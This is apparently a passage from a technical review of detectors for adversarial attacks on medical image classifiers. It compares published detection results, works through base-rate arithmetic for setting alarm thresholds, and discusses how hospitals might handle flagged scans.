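The number of neighbours within a distance $r$ of a point grows as $r^2$ on a flat sheet and as $r^3$ in a solid volume. With more dimensions, more of the neighbours lie near the outer edge, so their distances become nearly equal. Four neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 give an estimate of about 3.5 dimensions, while four at 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.0 give about 23. The method assumes that attacked images lie in regions of higher dimension than clean ones. Ma and colleagues computed one estimate at each layer of the classifier and combined them with logistic regression.

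Another approach fits a single Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, to the features of clean images. Its usual score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean $\mu$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the clean features:

$$d^2(x) = (f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu).$$

A large distance suggests an attack. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 among clean scans. Shifting the first by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score, while shifting the second by 0.5 adds 25. The detector is therefore sensitive to small shifts in directions where clean scans hardly vary. Joel and colleagues cite a detector of this type that Li and co-workers built for chest X-rays. It needs no adversarial images for fitting, but it assumes that clean features form one cluster. If healthy and diseased scans form two separate clusters, the mean can fall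 in the gap between them, and the detector would treat a scan there as perfectly normal. Fitting one Gaussian to each class is a simple remedy.

A random forest doesn't require the features to follow a distribution of any particular shape. Each of its many decision trees applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual features, such as whether feature 37 exceeds 0.8. The score is the share of trees that classify the image as adversarial. Developers have to train the forest on both clean and attacked images, so it relies on future attacks disturbing the features in much the same way as those in the training set.

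### Near-perfect scores on retinas, chests and skin

Ma and colleagues tested several of these detectors on the fundus, chest X-ray and skin classifiers that they had easily fooled. They used FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW to attack every test image that the classifier labelled correctly. They trained the detectors on 8,515 fundus images, 6,706 chest X-rays and 426 skin images, and tested them on 2,129, 1,677 and 107, respectively.

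The detectors were kernel density, LID, a random forest on the 128 deep features, and a support vector machine (SVM) on deep features quantised, or rounded, to a few levels. An SVM separates two groups with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The table gives each detector's AUC in percent.

| Images | Attack | Kernel density | LID | Random forest | SVM, quantised features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
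| Fundus | FGSM | 100.00 | 94.20 | 99.97 | 98.87 |
| | BIM | 100.00 | 99.63 | 100.00 | 99.82 |
| | PGD | 100.00 | 99.52 | 100.00 | 99.91 |
| | CW | 100.00 | 99.20 | 99.99 | 99.95 |
| Chest X-ray | FGSM | 99.29 | 78.40 | 99.97 | 87.63 |
| | BIM | 100.00 | 96.92 | 100.00 | 96.35 |
| | PGD | 100.00 | 95.20 | 100.00 | 92.07 |
| | CW | 100.00 | 96.74 | 100.00 | 99.16 |
| Skin | FGSM | 100.00 | 64.83 | 98.65 | 86.53 |
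| | BIM | 100.00 | 95.37 | 99.77 | 89.27 |
| | PGD | 100.00 | 92.72 | 99.48 | 95.45 |
| | CW | 100.00 | 95.90 | 99.78 | 93.92 |

Kernel density scored above 99% in every test, using only one number per scan. LID scored lowest on FGSM for all three kinds of image, and its 65% on skin images was not far above chance. This may be partly because FGSM often fails on skin images, where it left the classifier with 30% accuracy at a budget of 1/255. An attacked image whose predicted class hasn't changed is less likely to look unusual.

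The results are too strong for small flaws in the test to explain, but they are less conclusive than the scores of 100% suggest. Ma and colleagues don't state the perturbation budget for the detection experiments, and detection depends heavily on it. The skin test is also very small. At the classifier's 87.6% accuracy, only about 94 of the 107 images would have been eligible for attack. A detector that raised no false alarms on 94 clean images could still have an actual false positive rate of about 3%.

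Leaving out the images that the classifier got wrong may also have made the task easier. A hospital's detector will receive clean scans that the classifier misclassifies, and some of those will have unusual features because they are blurred, rare or badly positioned. If the clean half of the test excluded such scans too, the measured AUC is too high.

Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on one attack, either FGSM or PGD, and tested them on the other three, with an AUC of 100% in every case. However, they used the whole pool of images for both training and testing, so every clean image in the test had also been in the training set. A random forest can memorise its training set almost completely. On skin images, the detectors did better against new attacks than they had against attacks used in training when the images were held out, which is what memorisation would produce. The experiment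 gives little reason to expect perfect transfer to new patients.

### Why attacked scans stand out

Ma and colleagues report that the same kinds of detector often have an AUC below 80% against FGSM and BIM on everyday photographs. They attribute the difference between photographs and medical scans to how a classifier represents them. At a late layer of ResNet-50, a scan activates a small region of the feature map in a simple pattern, so a small distortion is easier to detect than in a photograph, which activates a large part of the map.

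They also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to the output. In an attacked photograph of a cat, the highlighted area stayed on the cat, moving from the ear to the face. In attacked medical images, it moved from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. They conclude that standard attacks disturb wide areas outside the diseased region and so produce features that no clean scan would have.

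The maps come from a handful of example images, so they illustrate this explanation more than they prove it. Excessive attack strength could also explain much of the evidence. PGD keeps raising the loss for all 20 steps, even after the label changes. A budget of 0.3/255 was almost enough to defeat the chest X-ray classifier completely, so a larger budget could push the features far past the decision boundary, into regions where clean scans are never found. LID's weak results on single-step FGSM are consistent with excessive attack strength. Stopping each attack as soon as the diagnosis changes and measuring the AUC again would test this directly.

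Ma and colleagues themselves say that attacks developed for everyday photographs are not really adversarial in a pathological sense. They suggest that attackers could instead target the diseased region and produce features that are hard to distinguish from normal ones. *LatAtk* has since presented an attack designed around the lesion area and intended to transfer between models. A detector validated only on whole-image PGD may do much worse against this attack, so developers should include lesion-focused attacks in the test set even if they assume the attacker knows nothing about the detector.

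### Five detectors on cancer scans

Joel and colleagues tested a wider range of perturbation sizes and included full detector networks. They used 2,600 lung nodules from 1,018 chest CT scans, 1,696 lesions from the mammograms of 1,566 patients, and 4,000 brain lesions from the MRI scans of 831 patients. For each dataset, they took a VGG16 network pre-trained on other images and trained it to predict whether a malignancy was present. The networks' accuracy on clean images was 75.4% for CT, 76.4% for mammography and 92.4% for MRI.

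They then trained five detectors on clean images and copies of them attacked with BIM. Two were full networks, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, that took the image as input. The other three were logistic regression, a random forest and an SVM, which used deep features from a DenseNet-121. The team tested all five on FGSM, PGD and BIM images. The attacker had the classifier's weights but ignored the detectors.

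The table shows accuracy under PGD on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, so 50% is chance. In each cell, the first figure is for a budget of 0.004 (about 1/255) and the second is for 0.008.

| Detector | CT | Mammography | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 90.0 / 92.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7 / 99.8 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 80.5 / 93.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.1 / 96.9 | 75.6 / 84.2 | 93.9 / 95.3 |
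| Random forest | 90.6 / 95.8 | 67.1 / 78.9 | 86.9 / 97.9 |
| SVM | 92.6 / 96.2 | 74.4 / 82.0 | 83.9 / 84.1 |

The two networks were clearly best on CT and mammography. Joel and colleagues rate them the most reliable overall and the random forest the weakest. On MRI, however, logistic regression beat both networks at the smaller budget, and the random forest beat both at the larger one.

Joel and colleagues' random forest reached only 67% accuracy on mammograms, while none of Ma and colleagues' random forests fell below an AUC of 98%. Accuracy at a fixed cut-off is a stricter measure than AUC, but the source of the features probably matters more. Ma and colleagues took features from the classifier under attack, which the attack is designed to change. Joel and colleagues attacked a VGG16 but took features from a separate DenseNet, which the perturbation was not designed to disturb. Dong and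 colleagues complain that differences in experimental settings like these make medical defences hard to compare.

None of the five detectors did better on BIM at the smaller budget than on PGD, even though they had trained on BIM. The random forest's accuracy on MRI fell from 86.9% under PGD to 70.9% under BIM, and the DenseNet's from 80.5% to 75.8%. PGD starts from random noise spread over the whole image, which may give detectors another trace to find.

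The main text describes a 2:1 split between training and test data but does not specify whether each patient's lesions were kept together. With nearly five brain lesions per patient, a split by lesion could have raised the MRI scores, although the two networks scored lowest on MRI.

### When the perturbation is small

Every detector tended to do better as the perturbation grew. Joel and colleagues criticise many earlier medical studies for testing only one perturbation size, which hides this pattern. They find the pattern somewhat reassuring, because the small perturbations that a detector misses are also less likely to change the diagnosis.

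The MRI results are less reassuring. At a budget of 0.004, BIM had already cut the classifier's accuracy from 92.4% to about 8%, so a larger budget could do little more damage. At 0.008 the random forest reached 97.9% accuracy, which means it wrongly flagged at most 4.2% of clean images. Its accuracy at 0.004 was only 70.9%, which implies it caught at most 46% of the attacked images.

A detector can also have high accuracy on a balanced set and still raise many false alarms. The SVM scored the same 84.1% on MRI under all three attacks at 0.008, most likely because it caught every attacked image and made errors only on the clean ones, which were the same in each test. If so, it flagged about 32% of clean scans.

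Since training on smaller perturbations helps only up to a point, developers can choose a training budget by plotting the classifier's accuracy under attack and the detector's detection rate against $\epsilon$. The dangerous range is where accuracy has already dropped but the detection rate has not yet risen. A lower training budget is worth trying if it narrows that range. The range will differ between scan types. The chest X-ray classifier that failed at 0.3/255 needs a more sensitive detector than one that stays accurate until 1/255.

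Radiologists are unlikely to spot the adversarial images that a detector misses. Shi and co-workers compared an SVM detector with human specialists on chest X-rays and fundus photographs, and the detector was much better at spotting perturbations, according to Joel and colleagues.

### What discarding flagged scans can achieve

Joel and colleagues also measured how accurate the whole system was when the ResNet detector removed images before diagnosis. The test set again contained equal numbers of clean images and BIM copies, at a budget of 0.004. They compared this with adversarial training, in which they retrained the classifier on batches of half normal and half attacked images so that it would learn to diagnose both.

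| Classifier accuracy | CT | Mammography | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 75.4% | 76.4% | 92.4% |
| Mixed set, no defence | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Mixed set, detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Mixed set, adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Mixed set, both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

A detector removes images but does not improve the classifier's reading of the ones that remain. Let $c$ be the classifier's accuracy on clean images, $w$ the share of clean images wrongly discarded, $m$ the share of attacked images missed, and $a$ the classifier's accuracy on those missed images. Joel and colleagues left correctly discarded images out of the calculation but kept wrongly discarded ones in the denominator. Provided that the false alarms fall evenly on images the classifier would have read correctly and incorrectly, the accuracy is

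$$A = \frac{c\,(1-w) + a\,m}{1+m}.$$

A perfect detector has $w = m = 0$, which leaves $A = c$, so it cannot make a weak classifier more accurate than it was before the attack. On CT, the detector raised accuracy from 50.6% to 75.6%. The classifier's accuracy before the attack was 75.4%, so a better detector could have added almost nothing. The extra 0.2 points can arise when the classifier still correctly reads a few attacked images that the detector missed.

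On MRI, the 74.1% result is far below the clean accuracy of 92.4%. The detector's accuracy on this test was 85.8%, so $w$ and $m$ add up to 0.284. If every error had been a false alarm, the formula would give 66.2%. If every error had been a missed attack, and the missed images fooled the classifier as often as other attacked images, it would give 73.6%. The reported 74.1% is close to 73.6%, which suggests that the detector missed about a quarter of the attacked MRI images.

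The starting accuracy of 50% is not very informative, because it probably results from how the attack was run. For each dataset, the accuracy on clean images and the accuracy under PGD add up to about 100%: 75.4% and 25.6% for CT, 76.4% and 23.9% for mammography, 92.4% and 7.65% for MRI. This would happen if the attack reversed nearly every answer of a two-class classifier, making its wrong answers right. The attack code probably pushed each image away from the label the classifier had given it rather than from the correct label. The classifier would then score about 50% on an equal mix of clean and attacked images however good it is, so the gain from adding a detector depends mostly on the clean accuracy.

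The comparison with adversarial training also needs care, because the two defences' nearly equal CT scores, 75.6% and 75.8%, measure different things. The retrained classifier had to diagnose every image, while the detector's score leaves out patients whose attacked images it flagged, who got no automated reading. However, the main text doesn't make clear whether Joel and colleagues recomputed the attack against the retrained classifier. If they reused the old adversarial images, its score is too high.

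The team suggests that combining the detector with adversarial training may be more secure than using either alone. The table supports this for CT, but the detector alone did better than the combination for mammography, and adversarial training alone did better for MRI. The team also advises clinicians to supervise imaging algorithms closely, because neither defence fully removes the problem.

### Pathology detectors from 2026

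Recent work has moved to microscope images of tissue. Developers in this area increasingly build on foundation models, which are large networks that are trained on millions of images and supply features for many tasks. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed a single noise pattern that works on almost any image. Adding it to colorectal tissue images cut the accuracy of a classifier based on the model UNI2-h from 97.4% to 12.3%. It also cut accuracy on another model, Virchow2, from 97.2% to 25.5%, although the researchers had not used Virchow2 to compute it.

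They then trained two detector networks to separate clean images from perturbed ones.

| Detector size | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 million weights | 99.66% | 1.31% |
| 17.42 million weights | 99.78% | 0.48% |

Both detection rates were very high, and the larger network's main benefit was fewer false alarms. That matters in pathology, where software divides a slide into many small patches. On a clean slide with 1,000 patches, the small detector would wrongly flag about 13 and the large one about 5.

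This task was easier than most, however, because the attack added the same pattern to every image, which gave the detector a fixed target to learn. The perturbation budget was also large, at 20 on what appears to be the 0–255 scale, compared with about 1 to 2 in the cancer study. Wang and colleagues also computed separate perturbations for individual patches, which reduced accuracy on those patches to 0% and would be harder to detect.

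The attacker in these detection tests did not know about the detector. Wang and colleagues ran an adaptive test against another defence, a filter that blurs fine detail. The filter largely stopped the original adversarial pattern, but it failed after they recomputed the pattern to account for the filter. They did not run an adaptive test on the detector networks, so the 99% detection rates apply only to an attacker who hasn't adapted to the detector.

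Babuc, in *DAPHne*, a 2026 workshop paper, combines two quantities from the classifier into one score:

$$S(x) = \alpha\, g(x) + (1-\alpha)\,(1-c(x)).$$

Here $c(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class, and $g(x)$ is the normalised size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. The method relies on attacked images making the classifier less confident or more sensitive to small changes. It needs no adversarial images for calibration, because Babuc sets the threshold at the 98th percentile of scores on clean images, which gives a false positive rate of about 2%.

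At that threshold, the detector caught 84.6% of FGSM images with a budget of 2/255, 89.8% of PGD images at 4/255 and 92.3% at 8/255. LID caught 76.8%, 82.3% and 84.9%. These rates are closer to what a hospital needs to know than the AUCs from earlier studies, which look more impressive. For example, LID had a respectable AUC of 0.92 on FGSM images but missed nearly one in four of them.

The evidence is thin. One dataset has 4,049 single cells, the other has 76 gastrointestinal lesions, and only 15% of each was used for testing. The same detection rate (81.6%) and AUC (0.88) appear in one table for a single family of attacks and in another for a mixture of all attacks, so at least one of the entries may be wrong. There is also a tension in the method, because an attack that continues until the classifier is very confident in its wrong answer should lower both parts of the score. Babuc tested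 only attacks that ignored the detector and left adaptive ones to future work.

### Segmentation, 3D scans and vision-language models

Many medical networks return something other than a diagnosis. A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example to outline a tumour before radiotherapy. An attacker can shift the outline or make the tumour disappear without changing any overall class. Dong and colleagues argue that detection suits every imaging task because it works on the input. This is true of detectors that take raw pixels, but a detector that relies on a classifier's features has to be redesigned for segmentation, because a segmentation network's output and inner layers are structured differently.

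*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes a detector that uses the network's uncertainty about each pixel. At the most favourable settings, its average accuracy was 89.36% across several attacks that targeted general-purpose segmentation networks, not the detector. Medical images would be a hard test for this method, because the edge of a nodule in ultrasound is often uncertain even in an unaltered scan.

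Research on medical image segmentation has focused more on attacks and other defences than on detectors. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) introduces two attacks designed for ultrasound that don't need the model's weights. It tests three ways of reducing their effect when the model runs, but it does not test a detector.

The same is true of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024), which attacks several types of 3D network on four datasets, both with and without access to their weights. It is still useful for building a 3D detector because it adapts a 2D attack to volumes and includes another, VAFA, that works on volumes directly. Either attack could generate training images for the detector.

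Wang and colleagues showed that their noise pattern also affects vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image in words. A pathology assistant called SlideChat fell from 79.3% to 60.6% accuracy at predicting whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors when the pattern was computed against its image encoder. A detector that takes only the image could screen slides for such a model, but it would need testing on the pattern computed for that model's encoder.

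Detection is more advanced for general vision-language models. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD images and reports that the detector still performs well against four other attacks. The evaluation includes attackers who know about the detector, but it uses everyday photographs from standard collections.

*When Background Matters* (2026) presents an attack on medical models that alters the background of the scan and needs no access to the target model. Medical interns rated how misleading the models' answers were and how well the images kept their quality. The study did not include a detector. If Ma and colleagues are right that changes outside the diseased area make attacked scans easy to detect, this attack should be relatively easy to catch, but their evidence comes from classifiers and may not carry over to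 models that answer in words.

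## Setting the alarm threshold and handling flagged scans

Hospitals usually set a threshold for the detector's score, and the system flags every scan that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Because nearly all the scans in a hospital are clean, the hospital should choose the threshold based mainly on how many false alarms it raises.

### From a score to an alarm

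The developer starts with the false positive rate that staff can tolerate, runs the detector on clean scans held out of training, and sorts their scores. With 20,000 clean scans and a tolerable rate of 0.1%, the threshold goes between the 20th and 21st highest scores, so 20 scans raise an alarm. The developer then runs the detector on attacked scans, and the detection rate is the share that score above the same threshold.

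The developer sets the threshold using only clean scans. A new kind of attack may therefore lower the detection rate, but it won't change how often clean scans raise alarms. A new scanner can change how often that happens. Because the threshold was chosen to fit one set of clean scans, the developer should measure the false positive rate again on a new set.

### Why AUC and balanced accuracy mislead

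AUC summarises the detector's performance over every possible threshold, including many that no hospital would use. Suppose that 1% of clean scans, perhaps those of patients with metal implants, score higher than every attacked scan, and the other 99% score lower than every attacked scan. The AUC is then 99%, yet at any threshold with a false positive rate below 1%, the detector catches no attacked scans.

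Detectors with similar AUCs can catch very different shares of attacked images at the same false-alarm rate. *Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021) reports AUCs for detectors on retinal photographs, along with detection rates at thresholds that flag 10% of clean images. Against one attack that also imitates the features of clean images, a local intrinsic dimensionality detector had an AUC of 79.9% and caught 30.6% of attacked images. A Mahalanobis detector, used with a filter that compresses each image first, had a slightly higher AUC of 80.7% but caught only 3.7%, less than flagging 10% of images at random would catch.

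The problem with accuracy on a half-adversarial test set, the measure that Joel and colleagues use, is that it gives false alarms and missed attacks equal weight. With detection rate $d$ and false positive rate $f$, this accuracy equals $(d + 1 - f)/2$. A detector that catches 90.01% of attacks and flags 0.01% of clean scans scores 95%, and so does one that catches every attack and flags 10% of clean scans. In a hospital where 10 of 100,000 scans are tampered with, the first would raise about 10 false alarms and the second about 10,000.

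One hospital had this problem with software that detects blocked brain arteries. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software caught every blockage there and correctly cleared 92% of the other patients, but 67% of its alerts were false. The manufacturer had reported that 95–98% of alerts were real, based on groups in which 45–62% of patients had a blockage. At the hospital, only 4.1% did. The hospital stopped using the software. The percentages are rough because the hospital's sample had only 48 patients and two blockages, but a drop from the manufacturer's figures is expected when blockages are so much rarer.

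### Ten tampered scans in 100,000

The following example is hypothetical, since nobody knows how often attackers alter scans. A hospital processes 100,000 scans a year, and 10 of them are adversarial. Its detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, which would look respectable in a results table. The expected numbers of true and false flags are

$$10 \times 0.95 = 9.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 99{,}990 \times 0.05 \approx 5{,}000 .$$

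About 0.2% of the flagged scans, or one in 527, are actually adversarial. Staff would handle nearly 14 flags a day and see an adversarial scan about every five weeks.

Improving the detection rate barely increases the share of flags that are real attacks, which would still be 0.2% if the detector caught all 10. Lowering the false positive rate increases that share much more, as the table shows. The table keeps the detection rate at 95%, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold also misses more attacks.

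| False positive rate | False flags a year | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.0095% | 9.5 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 90% |

If $\pi$ is the share of scans that are adversarial and $q$ is the share of flags that should be real, the false positive rate has to be

$$f = d\,\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

For half the flagged scans to be adversarial, the false-alarm rate $f$ must be about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in 10,500 clean scans. Even a detector with an AUC of 99.99% could miss every adversarial scan at that false-alarm rate.

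The same arithmetic applies to the detector's own output. A detector trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images learns probabilities that hold for that mixture, where a score of 96% adversarial means odds of 24 to 1. In this hospital, clean scans outnumber adversarial ones by 9,999 to 1, so the odds become 24 to 9,999 and the actual probability is about 0.24%. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore has no special meaning in a clinic, and the interface should probably not show radiologists the raw percentage.

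Computer security has faced this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. Even with perfect detection, a third of the alarms would be false at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, and about 98% would be false at one in 1,000. He concluded that the false alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how useful such a system can be. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers still don't have a clear idea of how low the rate has to be.

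The hypothetical hospital example may well assume too many attacks. With one adversarial scan a year instead of 10, only 9% of flags would be real at a false positive rate of 0.0095%. With none, every flag is false, whatever the threshold. A hospital can't calculate the share of real flags in advance, so setting the threshold by workload is more practical. One false flag a week, for example, corresponds to a false positive rate of about 0.05%.

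### How many clean scans it takes to verify the rate

A claim of 0.0095% needs a large test. If a detector has a false positive rate $f$, the chance that it raises no false alarm on $n$ independent clean scans is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $n$ gives the rule of three:

$$n \approx \frac{3}{f}.$$

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.0095%, the developer needs about 32,000 clean scans with no false positives. Having no false positives on 107 scans, the size of the skin test set used by Ma and colleagues, would show only that the rate is below about 2.8%, which could still mean up to 2,800 false positives a year at the hypothetical hospital.

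A detector whose true false-alarm rate is exactly 0.0095% would raise three false alarms on average in 32,000 scans and would pass the test only one time in 20. Its true rate would need to be about ten times lower for it to pass three times out of four. If one false alarm occurs, the developer needs about 50,000 scans to support the same claim.

The scans also have to be independent, so 100 similar slices from each of 320 CT scans don't count as 32,000 scans. The hospital in the example would take about four months to collect enough whole scans.

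### What to do with a flagged scan

Withholding the classifier's result is safer than showing it with a warning, because radiologists are more likely to make mistakes when they see a wrong AI result. The table lists the main responses to a flagged scan and their drawbacks.

| Response | Delay | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model's output | None if a radiologist reads every scan; otherwise until one is free | None in itself |
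| Send the scan to a radiologist | The ordinary reading queue | A short extra check, or a full reading if the AI was working alone |
| Fetch the original from the scanner and compare | Seconds if automated, perhaps hours if not | Little if automated; otherwise a technician's time |
| Log the scan for investigation | None for the patient | Security staff's time for each flag they examine |

If the classifier moves urgent scans up the reading queue, withholding its output for a flagged scan may make an urgent patient wait longer. Moving every flagged scan to the front would avoid this delay, but a patient could then jump the queue just by triggering the detector. The safer default is to order flagged scans by the referring doctor's urgency rating, as would happen without AI.

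The radiologist's job is to diagnose the patient. They shouldn't have to decide whether the flag is correct, because the perturbation is usually too faint for them to see. For the same reason, the altered image is normally still good enough for a person to read.

Some evidence of how false alarms affect reading time comes from software that flags bleeding in the brain. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) reports that, among head CT scans in which the radiologist found no bleed, those the software had wrongly flagged took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read, compared with 8 minutes 38 seconds for unflagged ones. The flag may not have caused the whole difference, since scans that software misclassifies may also be harder for people to read.

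At 62 extra seconds each, 5,000 false flags would take up about 86 hours of radiologists' time a year. If the AI had been working without a radiologist, each false flag would need a full reading, which for head CTs would take about 720 hours in total. At a false positive rate of 0.0095%, that total would be less than an hour and a half.

Comparing the flagged scan with the original on the scanner is the most informative check, because it also exposes tampering that happened before the scan reached the archive. If the copies differ by more than legitimate conversion and resizing can explain, the product can run the classifier again on the original. Staff need to fetch the original quickly, because scanners have limited storage and may delete old images. A photograph that a clinic took and submitted may have no independent original, in which case the insurer or hospital would have to ask for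 a new photograph. Repeating an X-ray or CT exposes the patient to more radiation, so it is a poor routine response to a flag that is probably false.

The log should hold the exact pixels the detector received, the score, the versions of both networks and the route the file took. Storing these records costs little, but investigating flags takes a lot of staff time. If each flag took half an hour, 5,000 would take 2,500 hours, which is more than one person's working year.

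*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal costs too much and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. A hospital could compromise by handling single flags automatically and investigating clusters. At a false positive rate of 0.0095%, independent false alarms would produce three flags in one day about once in a thousand years, so such a cluster would point to an attack or, more often, a technical fault that makes many clean scans look odd at once.

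### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false alarms stop responding to them, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites estimates that 80–99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically unimportant, and describes staff silencing, disabling or ignoring them. The hypothetical detector would be above that range, with 99.8% of its flags false. Its flags would also add to the alerts staff already receive. A quality manager quoted in *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* says hospital software already produces more alerts than staff can follow up.

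Radiologists have reacted similarly to AI. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who had access to a brain-bleed detector in routine work. Only 18.5% agreed that false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 33.8% thought the time spent on them outweighed the benefits. Two of the 65 said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their own first impression. The survey collected opinions from one practice and did not measure behaviour, but the tool had a realistic false alarm burden. In the study of reading times at a national teleradiology practice, 21.1% of alerts were real.

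Radiologists would probably trust an adversarial-image detector less than software that flags suspected bleeds. When that software flags a bleed, a radiologist can look at the marked spot and see that it is only a calcification. An adversarial flag gives them nothing visible to check, so they can judge the detector only by how often it has been right. If only one flag in 527 is real, they learn to dismiss them. This is another reason to automate the comparison with the original and leave radiologists out of that decision.

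Raising the alarm threshold reduces the number of flagged scans but can also let tampered ones through. For bedside monitors, *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* notes that higher thresholds mean fewer alarms but later warnings. A tampered scan that scores below the new threshold may never trigger even a late warning, because the system accepts the image and may not examine it again.

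### Triggering flags on purpose

An attacker can use the detector to cause disruption without changing any diagnoses. Someone with access to the archive could run an easily detected attack on 200 scans in a morning, and a detector with a 95% detection rate would flag about 190 of them. The product would withhold its results for those scans, radiologists would have to read them without it, and any service that relied on the AI working alone would stop. This is easier than an attack meant to change a diagnosis because the perturbation doesn't have to fool the classifier or evade the detector.

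Lowering the false positive rate does not protect against an attacker who floods the detector with altered images, because those flags are correct. Raising the threshold to stop the flood could be what the attacker wants, if they are preparing a subtler attack for later. Axelsson mentions that intruders similarly do best to deal with burglar alarms in the daytime, when guards have grown used to false alarms.

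The hospital should decide in advance how to respond to a sudden rise in flagged scans. It can keep the threshold fixed, switch to reading without AI, and look for what the flagged scans have in common, such as a scanner, workstation or user account. This requires enough radiologists to cover the work until the investigation ends. A hospital that has reduced its staff because the AI handles part of the reading is the most exposed to such disruption.

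## Failures on unfamiliar attacks, scanners and model versions

A detector's measured detection rate and false positive rate hold only while new attacks and scans resemble the ones in the test. They can stop holding even if nobody tries to evade the detector, such as when an attacker happens to use a method that the developer didn't train on, a hospital replaces a scanner, or a vendor updates the classifier.

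### Attacks missing from the training set

Metzen and colleagues trained each detector on one attack and tested it on the others. Their ImageNet experiment used FGSM and the L∞ and L2 versions of both the basic iterative method and DeepFool. L∞ measures a perturbation by its largest change to any value, and L2 by its Euclidean length. The table gives accuracy on a test set in which half the images were adversarial.

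| Trained on | FGSM | Iterative L∞ | Iterative L2 | DeepFool L2 | DeepFool L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| Iterative L∞ | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| Iterative L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool L∞ | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

The accuracy of the detector trained on FGSM fell from 89% to 66% on the iterative L2 attack, and its detection rate fell by more. Both tests used the same clean images, so the false positive rate $f$ was the same. The 89% accuracy means $f$ was at most 22%. At 66% accuracy, the detection rate on the L2 attack was 32% plus $f$, which is between 32% and 54%.

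Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. The table supports the claim about similarity better than the one about strength. The detector trained on the iterative L2 attack scored only 63% on FGSM, even though FGSM was the weakest attack. This is probably because FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, while an L2 attack concentrates its changes on the pixels where the gradient is largest.

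On ImageNet, detectors trained on DeepFool scored at least 81% against every attack tested. On CIFAR-10 they transferred badly to other attacks, though detectors trained on iterative attacks could detect DeepFool. The difference may come from where the team attached the detectors, since the DeepFool detectors were attached at a different point in the network from the others on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Whatever the cause, developers can't use transfer results from photographs to choose a training attack for an X-ray detector.

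On both datasets, detectors trained on small perturbations also worked well on larger ones from the same attack, but detectors trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones. Gong's and Joel's detectors had the same weakness.

A stronger attack can defeat a detector even when the developer trained the detector on it. Carlini and Wagner found this when they trained and tested the designs of Grosse and Gong on an attack that Carlini and Wagner had developed. On CIFAR-10, these detectors caught 70% of attacked images only at a 40% false positive rate. At that rate, a hospital with 100,000 scans a year would get 40,000 false flags.

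Carlini and Wagner tested other designs against the same attack, again without trying to evade them, and judged six of the ten much less effective than their inventors believed. One design runs the classifier repeatedly with some of its units randomly switched off and flags images whose predictions vary. On handwritten digits, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images with under 1% false positives, but only 75% of Carlini–Wagner images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of Carlini–Wagner images, so a harder dataset doesn't always make detection harder.

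Kernel density scored above 99% in all of Ma and colleagues' medical tests but failed completely on CIFAR-10. In 80% of cases, the attacked image had a higher density than the original, so it looked more typical of its new class than the original did of its own.

### Were the medical attacks too alike?

Ma and colleagues reported perfect transfer scores, which are doubtful because they trained and tested on the same images. Their choice of attacks further weakens the result.

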